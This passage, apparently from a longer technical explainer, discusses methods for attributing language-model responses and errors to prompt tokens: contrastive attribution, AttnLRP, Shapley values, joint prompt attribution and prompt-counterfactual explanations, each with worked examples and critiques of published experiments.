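The hypothesis is that this difference is positive on average for every token in the context. If "entence" in the label made "sentence" more probable later, it would have made the original response more probable and so lowered the score of "age". The model's choice of "entence" would then reflect the words that happened to be in the response, and would be weak evidence of which label works best.

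It is uncertain whether the effect applies here. *Llama See, Llama Do* tested GPT2 XL and four Llama models, but not this one, and it studied repetitions of the same token. "Entence" is only part of a word, and the model may process "sentence" as a different token. Scoring only the part of the response before "The sentence" would be one way to check. If "age" still had a negative score and "entence" still gained weight, this kind of repetition could not be the reason.

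### What the repair says about the training data

Shilpika and colleagues conclude that the combination of "Passage" and "Question" seems to have been unusual in the training data and that this confused the model. In *llms as black boxes*, a seminar abstract, Graziani claims more broadly that the score can help explain odd behaviour in terms of the quality of the training and the nature of the training data.

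The original response is evidence against this account of the Cassini prompt. Llama added the label "Answer:" on its own, which usually follows "Passage" and "Question" in a reading exercise. It seems to have recognised the format and continued it. The format is also common in reading tests. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions in the SuperGLUE benchmark, pairs each question with a text called a passage.

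"Passentence" makes the explanation harder to defend, because it must be much rarer in training data than "Passage", yet it led to the better response. The explanation could still hold if the model treats "Passentence" as a misspelling of "Sentence", and "Sentence" followed by "Question" was the familiar format. But this requires an extra assumption about how the model handles the non-word.

The prompt has other irregularities that could have contributed to the poor response. The quotation was probably left open, "it's" should be "its", and the probe is called "the Cassini". Changing the label worked without correcting any of these, but that doesn't show they had no effect. Closing the quotation might have worked equally well with the original label.

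The two OLMo models would allow a more direct test, because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. One could count how often each label appears before a question in that data and check whether the rarer labels lead to less coherent responses, although this would test the idea on a different model.

### Replacing every token with its likely alternatives

The researchers also tested systematically whether the tokens with large scores are the ones that alter the response when changed. For each prompt token, they kept the most probable candidates, just enough to cover 90% of the probability. They substituted each candidate into the prompt in turn, left the rest unchanged, and had the model respond again.

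In this experiment, the model wrote a new response each time, as it would for a user who edits a prompt, whereas the attribution score covers only a fixed response.

Shilpika and colleagues summarise the new responses with two measures. The exact-match rate is the share of responses identical to the original, token for token. Replacement entropy measures how varied the responses are. It uses the same formula as contextual entropy, but with the frequencies of whole responses in place of token weights.

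Suppose ten replacements for a word produce the original response six times and four other responses once each. The exact-match rate is 60%, and the replacement entropy is:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 1.23

If all ten responses were different, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. If all ten replacements led to the same new response, the entropy would be zero, and so would the exact-match rate, because no response would match the original. The entropy alone therefore can't show whether the replacements changed the response.

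Responses became more varied as scores moved away from zero in either direction, even where there were fewer candidate replacements. Tokens with near-zero scores had fewer candidates and lower replacement entropy, and replacing them was more likely to leave the response unchanged. Replacing tokens with high scores seldom produced the original response. The researchers describe a clear correlation across models and prompts, but they show it only in plots, without a coefficient.

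This is better evidence for the score than the repair of a single prompt, because it covers many tokens and new responses. It suggests that someone who wants a different response should start with the tokens whose scores are furthest from zero. That includes tokens with negative scores, even though one might expect replacing them to make the old response more likely. "Passage" fits this result because "age" had a negative score, and changing it led to a new response.

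Part of the correlation may come from the way the researchers chose the replacements. They found that when a token's score was near zero, the rest of the prompt often made that same token one of the top candidates, and they don't mention excluding it. If the original token has 95% of the probability, it is the only candidate in the 90% list. Replacing it with itself under greedy decoding should give the same response, so the token would appear perfectly stable without being tested. Excluding the original token and trying the same number of alternatives for every token would avoid this problem.

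With top-p sampling, some of the variation is due to chance. To find out how much comes from the replacements, one would need the exact-match rate for repeated runs of the original prompt.

Exact matching also counts a response that differs by one comma as new, just like one that gives a different year. The experiment can show that a token affects the wording of a response, but not whether changing the token improves it.

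### How much one repair can support

FNU Shilpika's staff profile at Argonne National Laboratory describes the method as guiding prompt engineering for large language models. The evidence for this so far is one repair, to a 31-word prompt on a model with 1.24 billion parameters. The August 2026 slides by Shilpika and colleagues present only this repair.

The researchers don't report trying to correct the wrong answers to the Einstein question by rewording it, which would have been a harder test. Replacing the name or place wouldn't help, because that changes what the user is asking. Adding "if he ever did" might work better, but this takes several extra tokens, and the score compares only prompts of the same length.

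It is also unclear how many rewordings the researchers tried before finding one that worked. The seven prompts contain 226 words, so the greedy responses alone gave at least 1,800 scores across the eight models. With so many tokens, and several possible replacements for most of them, some edits would improve a response by chance. To know whether the score helps, one would need to count the failed edits too and compare the success rate with that of edits to randomly chosen tokens.

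The replacement experiment provides much of the data for such a count. Raters who didn't know which prompt had produced which response could judge whether each new response was better or worse than the original. If edits to tokens with large scores improved poor responses more often than other edits did, that would support using the score to repair prompts. If those edits changed responses more often but didn't improve them more often, the score would still show which tokens the response is sensitive to, but users would have to find better wording themselves.

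## Asking why the wrong token beat the right one

Most words in a prompt help determine the response's language, grammar and topic without causing its errors. A score for the whole response mixes these influences with the cause of the error, so a token can score highly just because the answer would be ungrammatical or off topic without it. Contrastive attribution narrows the question to why the model wrote a particular wrong token instead of the correct one, called the contrast token.

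Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this approach to language models. They gave GPT-2 "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" on its own usually give the highest score to the token just before it, here "from". This is correct but not very informative, because "from" is followed by a verb ending in "-ing" and fits "crying" or "walking" equally well. When Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", "dog" stood out. When they compared it with "walking", "stop" stood out, since people seldom ask anyone to stop a dog from walking.

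### How shared influences cancel

The quantity to explain is the logit difference, the wrong token's logit minus the contrast token's logit. It is positive when the model gives the wrong token the higher probability. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how probable any third token is.

We can see how the subtraction helps in the example where a bank balance led GPT-4o to give the wrong height for Mount Bartle Frere. With the balance in the prompt, the logit of "622" was 0.75 higher than that of "611". Suppose we could divide each logit among parts of the text as follows. We invented the individual contributions, but the differences match the measured probabilities.

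| Part of the text | Contribution to "622" | Contribution to "611" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1," (already written) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
| The words asking for a height in metres | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| "Mount Bartle Frere" | 2.00 | 6.95 | −4.95 |
| "$1,622 in my bank account" | 5.80 | 0.10 | 5.70 |
| Total | 21.80 | 21.05 | 0.75 |

Only the bank balance favours the wrong height, "622", over the right one, "611". The first two rows contribute most to the logit of "622", but they raise the logit of "611" just as much, so they cancel out. The name of the mountain would seem a minor cause of the error if we looked only at the logit of "622", but it raises the logit of "611" far more.

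If the same mistake occurred in a 200-token answer, the log-probability of the whole answer would be a sum of 200 terms, only one of which would concern the choice between the two heights. The other 199 terms are noise when someone can identify the wrong token, and this is the best argument for the contrastive approach.

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores find the right words, using pairs of sentences in which changing one word makes the grammar wrong. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". They ranked the input tokens by score, found the highest-ranked token that determines which word is correct, and averaged the reciprocals of these ranks, so a perfect method would get 1. With scores based on erasing one token at a time, adding the contrast raised the average from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 for gpt-neo.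 Random scores got 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for gpt-neo.

These gains are modest, and the contrast gave no clear advantage in cases where GPT-2 favoured the ungrammatical word. The erasure method averaged 0.55 in those cases with or without it. This may be a weakness of the test, which scores a method on whether it points to the word that should have determined the choice. A model that chose wrongly may not have used that word, in which case a faithful explanation would point to other words.

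Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 would choose. The students were right 61% of the time with no explanation and 65–66% of the time with contrastive explanations, slightly better than with the ordinary versions of the same methods. But when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52% of the time with contrastive explanations, which is about chance.

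The scores did reveal one kind of error that a user could correct. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of another gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced the choice.

### Passing relevance backwards

Erasing tokens one at a time requires running the model separately for each one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, instead divides the logit difference among the tokens in one backward pass. AttnLRP is a version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

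A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and processes these lists in a series of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. It multiplies that information by weights that determine how much of it to use. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules for passing relevance back through these operations:

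1. Where the network adds numbers together, each one receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If contributions of 5 and −1 produced a value of 4, and that value has a relevance of 2, they receive 2.5 and −0.5.
2. Where the network applies a function to a single number, the relevance passes through unchanged.
3. Where it multiplies two numbers, as attention does, each receives half.
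4. At the softmax that produces the attention weights, the relevance of each input is its value multiplied by its gradient. Some relevance can get lost at this step.
5. At the bottom of the network, one adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get its importance score.

A positive score means that the token favoured the wrong output token, and a negative score means that it favoured the contrast token.

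Programmers don't have to write these rules out layer by layer. Standard software already computes gradients, and multiplying each gradient by the corresponding value gives an older importance score called gradient times input. This score overcounts products. If a is 2 and b is 3, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to a is 3, and multiplying it by a gives 6. b also gets 6, so the contributions add up to 12. Arras and colleagues modify the network so that its output stays the same but the gradient at each product is half as large, which gives a and b a relevance of 3 each. They prove that a few changes of this kind make gradient times input equal to AttnLRP.

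Arras and colleagues tested the methods on the choice between singular and plural verbs, which should depend on the sentence's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed the subject among its two highest-scoring tokens 88% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary gradient times input and 24% for random scores. On the small version of GPT-2, AttnLRP did so 71% of the time, while another method, ALTI-Logit, reached 87%. They could not explain why the best method depends on the model family. They also evaluated only sentences where the model chose the right verb, so their results don't show how well AttnLRP explains mistakes.

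### Why relevance is not the effect of replacing a token

Replacing a token shows what the model would have done with a different prompt. Relevance divides the result for the original prompt among its tokens, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the half-and-half rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The scores depend on the order of operations, even though the function is the same. Setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in either case.

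They then compared AttnLRP's scores with those from removing one token at a time on BERT, the older model that Kim, Yi and colleagues used to weight replacements. The two kinds of score correlated at only 0.22 and 0.25 on two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP, a version that doesn't pass relevance through the attention weights, correlated with the removal scores at 0.52 on the first set but 0.26 on the second.

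A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that AttnLRP is worse at identifying important tokens. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most to the least relevant and once in the opposite order. The gap between the two results was larger for AttnLRP than for the scores from single removals, so AttnLRP separated important tokens from unimportant ones better. Still, a word's high relevance doesn't measure what would happen if a user changed it.

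The main advantage of relevance is speed. The attribution score tries every replacement in every position, which would take 600 million runs for a prompt of 12,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass for a prompt of any length, though both passes are slower on long prompts. However, it requires the model's weights and all its intermediate values, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide.

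### Finding the wrong token in real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to failures on four benchmarks that developers commonly use. They collected 926 failures from two small Qwen3 models, using greedy decoding. A failure had a clean pair if they could identify both the first wrong token and a suitable contrast token.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Average input tokens | Clean pair |
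|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using apps as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

The wrong token was the earliest one at which the response left a correct path. In GAIA2, that might be the first token of the name of the wrong app. Four large models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed a token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. In over 86% of cases, at least two models chose tokens within three positions of each other. They agreed on the exact token in 74% of IFEval cases, 57% of EvalPlus cases and 56% of MATH cases. The exact position matters because the logit difference compares two candidates for a single position, and three tokens earlier the model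 was choosing between different candidates.

To find the contrast token, Tan and colleagues looked through the model's ten most probable tokens at that position. If none was suitable, they consulted a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed, they worked one out themselves. Replacing the wrong token with the contrast token had to put the response back on a correct path. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the contrast token.

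Most failures didn't meet these conditions. The most common obstacle was the lack of a valid contrast token, which ruled out 67% of the failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2 and 38% on MATH. A small model may be unable to complete the task whichever token it gets at the critical point. On EvalPlus, the first wrong token couldn't be identified in 43% of cases, presumably because a faulty program often has no single point where it goes wrong. On IFEval, another 17% of responses never ended.

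The figures are rough because they don't quite agree. A clean-pair rate of 20.8% would mean 55 clean cases among the IFEval failures, but Tan and colleagues' later analysis gives a total of 21. On either count, their findings apply to a minority of failures, which are the most favourable to the method because they were selected as cases where a single token could have saved the answer.

The requirement that the contrast token rescue the response may be stricter than necessary. In a small sample of 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each failure. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

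### Instructions with too little weight

For each clean failure, Tan and colleagues coloured the input tokens by relevance, and annotators judged whether the colouring explained the mistake. It did in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that relevant tokens had too little weight. Irrelevant tokens with too much weight were also common, particularly on EvalPlus and GAIA2.

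In one IFEval case, the user asks for a comma-free itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. Tan and colleagues chose "and" as the contrast token. The word "commas" in the prompt should have had strongly negative relevance, because it was the reason to avoid the comma. It did in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

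It isn't certain that the smaller model gave the prohibition too little weight. In a separate comparison of methods on this case, Tan and colleagues report that AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". Both observations could be true if these words pushed the model towards a comma, perhaps because the prohibition mentioned commas. Repeating the ban might help if it had too little weight, but could make things worse if it made commas more likely. Asking for short phrases joined by "and" would avoid mentioning commas.

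An EvalPlus case shows the opposite fault. The task is to list the even digits between two numbers, a and b, and one of the examples gives the larger number first. A correct program therefore has to start from the smaller number, with "range(min". Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a" instead. The token "(a", which also appears in the first line of the function, had high relevance in that model and much less in Qwen3-8B. The small model seems to have copied a fragment it had just seen, as in the contextual entrainment described earlier.

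You can't judge that a token has too little weight without some idea of how much it should have, which AttnLRP doesn't provide. The annotators judged this by eye, knowing that the answer was wrong. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators choosing among three categories agreed on the pattern in only 39% of 18 IFEval cases and 58% of 12 EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 83% of 24 EvalPlus cases. The discussion may have made the categories clearer or taught the annotators to make the same guesses. Someone who hadn't taken part might still interpret the same colours differently.

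Larger models can serve as a rough standard for comparison, as in the comma example. When Tan and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, most of the logit differences fell. The instructions now clearly favoured the contrast token, which they had not done in the smallest model. Part of this change follows from the method, since the relevances add up to roughly the logit difference and their total has to fall with it. But the fall could have come entirely from other parts of the text, so the change in the instructions' relevance is informative.

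They saw a similar shift across training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest changes early in fine-tuning. But they had selected those failures at an early checkpoint, so some later improvement was likely regardless.

### Errors that the heatmap didn't explain

When the relevance of the input tokens didn't explain an error, Tan and colleagues traced how relevance moved between positions from layer to layer. In one case, the user asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word first. After repeating it, Qwen3-0.6B should have opened the brackets for the first name. Instead it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, with a logit difference of 5.25. Up to the middle layers, the evidence for the brackets was about as strong as the evidence for "First", and briefly stronger. Several later layers then added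 enough to "First" to make it the output. This shows where in the network the error arose, but it doesn't help the user find anything to reword beyond the instruction to repeat the request, which was already the obvious candidate.

On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after this analysis. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and had to supply the next digit. The result is 1.4148, so the digit should have been 1, but the model wrote 0. The model made an arithmetic error that probably wasn't caused by any word in the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it would require tracing individual neurons through the calculation.

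In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the model's internal biases and the marker that opens the text, and very little came from the reasoning so far. Such markers often receive a lot of relevance whatever the prompt contains, so Tan and colleagues leave them out when scaling a heatmap's colours. This makes the other tokens easier to compare, but it can make one of them look decisive even when all of them together contributed little.

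For three of the benchmarks, they switched off thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They left it on for GAIA2, whose tasks take many steps. They then repeated the 21 clean IFEval cases with thinking switched on. The annotations stayed the same in 16 cases, the reasoning led to a different pair of tokens in four, and the model never stopped writing in the remaining one. The share of failures due only to underweighted tokens was 70% without thinking and 58% with it, but with about 20 cases each, that difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that thinking doesn't interfere with the method on short prompts with explicit instructions, but they are weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

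### Masking the tokens with the highest scores

Tan and colleagues also tested the scores' faithfulness on 60 randomly chosen failures from the four benchmarks. They ranked the input tokens by score and masked them in that order until the wrong token was no longer the most probable.

| Method | Average number of masked tokens | Failures where the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
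| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP needed fewer than half as many tokens as the method based on gradients alone, which is good evidence that its ranking contains useful information. But the gradient method also succeeded in 58 of the 60 cases, so many of these errors seem to have been easy to change. Tan and colleagues don't report how many tokens one has to mask at random to get the same result, which would be useful to know.

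They call the last column the "fix rate", but the test only shows that one wrong token is no longer the model's top prediction. Suppose that token has a logit of 10, another wrong token 9 and the contrast token 8. If masking lowers the first to 8.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the model predicts the second wrong token instead. Even if the contrast token does rank first, the rest of the answer may still be wrong. The researchers had checked that the contrast token could correct the response under the original prompt, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer under the masked one.

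Masking may also remove something the user needs. Without "(a", the program's first line no longer makes sense, and without "Japan" the itinerary could be for anywhere. The model's input at the critical point also includes the answer it has written so far, so some masked tokens may not be from the prompt. If "halls" in the itinerary was masked, for example, the user could not have reworded it.

Tan and colleagues propose using these scores to find the parts of a prompt that need rewording. That seems reasonable when irrelevant tokens have too much weight, since one can often delete or replace them. It is less suited to their most common pattern, in which the model neglects an instruction. Removing the words that favoured the error doesn't strengthen the instruction, and the token that needs editing has a score close to zero. To find out whether the scores help, one would have to generate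 full answers to reworded prompts.

### Failures with no single wrong token

A poor answer with no single wrong token has no logit difference to explain. Tan and colleagues leave another group of failures to future work, in which small errors build up over several steps of reasoning. They suggest comparing whole phrases or steps instead of tokens.

One option is to return to the log-probability of the whole response but keep the signs and speed of relevance propagation. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the change in log-probability among those tokens.

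An ordinary gradient doesn't work for this because it describes only small changes. Suppose a step in the network squares its input. If the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12 over a distance of 2. DeltaTrace instead uses the average slope between the two points, 8 / 2 = 4, which gives exactly 8. It uses a similar rule for every operation, so the contributions of all the tokens add up to the measured change. A sentence's contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions.

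Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with AttnLRP on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B. They tested how well each method's ranking identified the tokens whose deletion makes the response less probable. DeltaTrace did better on 12 of the 13. But they compared the methods on whole responses, and AttnLRP might do better on single logit differences, which is what Tan and colleagues used it for.

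DeltaTrace doesn't separate the cause of a fault from everything else that made the response probable, which was the original objection to scoring whole responses. One could recover some of the contrast by writing a better response by hand, running the method on both, and subtracting one set of contributions from the other. Prompt words that support both responses equally would then cancel, much as they do when comparing two tokens. But there are usually many better responses, and the result would depend on which one was written.

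Ambiguous prompts cause a different problem. If somebody asks for "the best route to the bank" and means a river bank, the model may give flawless directions to a high street bank. Every token is then right for one reading of the prompt and wrong for the other. The fault exists before the model writes anything, so it might be better to look for it in how the model represents the prompt.

*Localizing Prompt Ambiguity in Large Language Models with Probe-Targeted Attribution* (2026) pursues this idea. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from a model's internal values, in this case whether the prompt is ambiguous. Methods like relevance propagation can divide up any number that a network computes, so they can start from the probe's output instead of a logit difference and pass it back to the prompt tokens. This requires neither a response nor a contrast token. Ideally,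 "bank" should get the highest score.

The explanation is only as reliable as the probe. Arras and colleagues point out that probing is correlational, so a probe can detect information in the model's internal values that the model doesn't use. The probe might also have learned a shortcut, such as treating short prompts as ambiguous, and the scores would then explain the shortcut. A user could test the diagnosis by replacing "bank" with "river bank" and sampling several answers to each version. If the original prompt produces a mixture of readings and the reworded one doesn't, the ambiguity affected the answers. If the model took "bank" to mean a bank branch every time, the word was ambiguous to the user but perhaps not to the model, and only a change in the answers after rewording would show that the wording mattered.

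## Failures caused by several tokens together

The attribution score and relevance propagation both score each prompt token separately. These scores can lead to the wrong edit, or to none at all, when words in the prompt repeat or depend on each other, as they often do. Changing the token with the highest score works if a token has much the same effect whatever else is in the prompt.

### Redundancy and conjunction

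Suppose a prompt contains two tokens, A and B, and the model gives a bad answer with probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. The prompt about Mount Bartle Frere might behave like this if it mentioned 1,622 twice, once as a bank balance and once as a house number. Removing only one token leaves the probability at 0.9, so a scan that removes one token at a time gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. The tokens are redundant, because either is enough to cause the failure.

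In a conjunction, the failure is likely only when both tokens are present. Conflicting instructions can have this effect. A user might ask for a single sentence and also for a full list of EU members, and get a muddled answer that neither request would produce alone. If the bad answer has a probability of 0.9 with both tokens A and B and 0.1 otherwise, removing either token lowers the probability by 0.8, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. The two drops add up to 1.6, twice the drop from removing both.

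The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the response's probability when that token is added to the prompt, taken over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time. If two tokens are redundant, the first one added raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. In a conjunction, the last token added makes the whole difference, and each again gets 0.4. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.8.

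But the Shapley value can't tell the two cases apart, and they require different repairs. With redundant tokens the user has to change both, while in a conjunction changing one is enough. The interaction between the tokens does separate them:

interaction = P(both present) − P(only A) − P(only B) + P(neither)

| | Redundancy | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing one token | 0 | 0.8 |
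| Drop from removing both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each token | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.8 | 0.8 |

An interaction of zero means the two effects add up. Someone who has already removed A and B separately can calculate the interaction by running the model once more with both removed.

Both patterns occur in practice. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that contains both "publishing" and "publish". Masking either word alone left Llama 2's response much the same, and only masking both changed it substantially. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to illustrate words that work in combination. Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, although neither word is praise without the other.

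### Why leaving a token open doesn't solve the problem

A word that the prompt states twice gets an attribution score near zero and a low contextual entropy, as "list" did in the earlier case where the context implied it. A predictable word that doesn't affect the response, such as "of" in "a summary of the report", can get the same values.

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary "in French" and later refers to "the French summary". The probability that the response starts with a French word is 0.9 if the prompt contains at least one of these mentions, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each mention gets a score of zero.

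Leaving both mentions open at once shows that they matter. If "French" in both positions has a weight of 0.3 and some other language in both has 0.7, the average probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The score for the pair is ln(0.9 / 0.34), or 0.97. Scoring pairs can take a lot of computation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs of replacements.

### Words split into several tokens

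A single word can cause the same trouble if the model splits it into several tokens, because those tokens are partly redundant. Llama, for example, splits "Passage" into "Pass" and "age".

Replacing one piece also often produces a non-word, such as "Passentence", and can never turn "Passage" into "Text" or "Article", the alternatives a user would want to compare. The score for "age" is therefore weak evidence of whether "Passage" was a good label.

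Adding up the ordinary scores of the pieces doesn't fix this. The correct sum is the score of one piece with the other in place, plus the score of the other piece with the first left open. For the two mentions of "French", the correct sum is 0 + 0.97 = 0.97, while the two ordinary scores add up to zero.

Treating whole words as the units is simpler. Methods that mask or delete text can do this easily by removing all of a word's tokens together, which never produces a non-word. For longer prompts, the units can be sentences or entire documents.

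### Searching for the most influential set

Joint Prompt Attribution, or JoPA, looks for a set of tokens that matter together. Chang and colleagues first called the method XPrompt and published it under its present name in *JoPA* (2025). The user chooses the size of the set, k, and the method tries to find the k tokens that maximise this difference for a fixed response:

P(response | full prompt) − P(response | prompt with the k tokens masked)

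A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three, so trying them all would take too long. The 2024 version searches as follows:

1. Compute one gradient for each token, which estimates how sharply the response's probability would change if that token faded out.
2. Mask the k tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring large gradients, and swap them.
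4. Keep the swap if it makes the response less probable, and undo it otherwise. Then repeat from step 3.

Chang and colleagues tested this method on the 7-billion-parameter chat models Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used 100 to 120 prompts from each of three datasets, which covered general instructions, headline writing for technology news, and mental health counselling questions. They compared the method with single-token removal from Captum, a software library for explaining models. The Captum tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* demonstrates that kind of removal on a prompt about a lawyer called Dave who "lives in Palm Coast, FL". This prompt might contain redundancy, since "Palm Coast" still suggests Florida without "FL".

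The table gives the share of the response's original probability that remained after masking three tokens on Llama 2.

| How the tokens were chosen | Instructions | News | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Single-token removal | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Joint search | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The joint search did best everywhere, partly because it searches for exactly what the table measures. A more informative test is to have the model respond to the masked prompt and compare the new response with the original. On the counselling prompts, the two responses overlapped less with the joint search than with single-token removal for Llama 2 (0.40 against 0.49, where 1 means identical wording), but about equally for Vicuna (0.427 against 0.433).

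The gap between the methods is largest on the news prompts, perhaps because news items contain a lot of repetition. But a gradient method that also scores tokens one at a time lowered the remaining probability to 0.82 on the same prompts, so some of the gap arises because the competing method is weak, not because of joint effects.

Chang and colleagues also report that their search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for Captum. The difference reflects the software more than the two approaches. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, removing tokens one at a time takes one run of the model per token. The joint search also needs a run for each swap, and it was still finding slightly better sets after 50 swaps. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the two methods should take about as long as each other if both measure a fixed response.

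The search can also miss the cases that motivate it. If A and B are perfectly redundant, both have gradients near zero, so neither is likely to be in the starting set. Swapping in A alone leaves the probability at 0.9, and the search undoes the swap because nothing improved. It finds the pair only if one token is already in the set when it tries the other. Real tokens are seldom perfectly redundant, and the small effect each has alone may be enough to guide the search, as seems to have happened with "publishing" and "publish".

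Even a successful search returns only a set of tokens, without showing whether they duplicate each other, depend on each other or have effects that add up. The user also has to choose k in advance.

### Finding a smallest set that removes the fault

A user who gets a poor answer usually wants to remove a particular fault and doesn't mind if the rest of the response stays the same. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) therefore measures a property of the responses, such as toxicity, instead of the probability of one fixed response. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences in the prompt whose masking brings the property below a threshold. The set must be minimal, so masking only part of it would not be enough.

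Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to the original prompt and have a classifier score them. Stop if the combined score isn't above the threshold.
2. Replace each element of the prompt with underscores in turn, sample new responses and score these as well.
3. Record every single element whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining elements into pairs, then larger sets, starting with those whose members had the most effect singly. When a set works, discard all larger sets that contain it.

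Goethals and colleagues ran the search on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. It ended after five explanations or 60 seconds.

This procedure distinguishes conjunction from redundancy without calculating an interaction. If the fault requires both A and B, masking either removes it, and the algorithm returns two explanations of one word each. If A and B are redundant, so that either is enough to cause the fault, the algorithm returns the pair as one explanation. A returned pair doesn't prove redundancy, because the two words can also be independent causes whose effects are so weak that masking only one doesn't bring the score below the threshold.

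In one of their experiments, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged whether the stories leaned to the political right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten attempts. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to zero, and masking "challenges" or "to" reduced it to one. For Llama, masking either "RFK" alone or "accusation" and "after" together was enough.

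The word "to" seems unlikely to make a story right-leaning. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from eight to one, so the underscores may have changed how the model continued the headline. Smaller drops could well be chance. If masking a word left the true rate at 60%, ten samples would still include four or fewer right-leaning stories about 17% of the time. For a headline of ten words, that would produce one or two false explanations.

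The explanations did carry over to other headlines. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that had appeared in explanations most often relative to how often they were used, and picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. For instance, "Netanyahu" became "Israeli prime minister", a longer phrase that the attribution score could not have covered. They didn't try synonyms for 20 other words, so some of the drop may come from rewording in general.

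They did make that comparison in an experiment with story prompts, where the units were sentences and the property was negative sentiment. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. The 0.03 difference is tiny compared with the variation among prompts. But in almost a third of cases the random sentence was also in an explanation, which would have narrowed the gap.

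One of the story prompts is a satirical argument about dog ownership. It contains the sentences "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral." OLMo's continuations had an average negative score of 0.99, and masking both sentences brought the score to zero. Masking either one alone did not bring it below the threshold, so testing one sentence at a time would have missed this repair.

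### Estimating interactions from a sample of masked prompts

Searching for sets can find one that works, but it doesn't show overall how the parts of a prompt combine. Kang and colleagues developed SPEX to estimate every important interaction at once.

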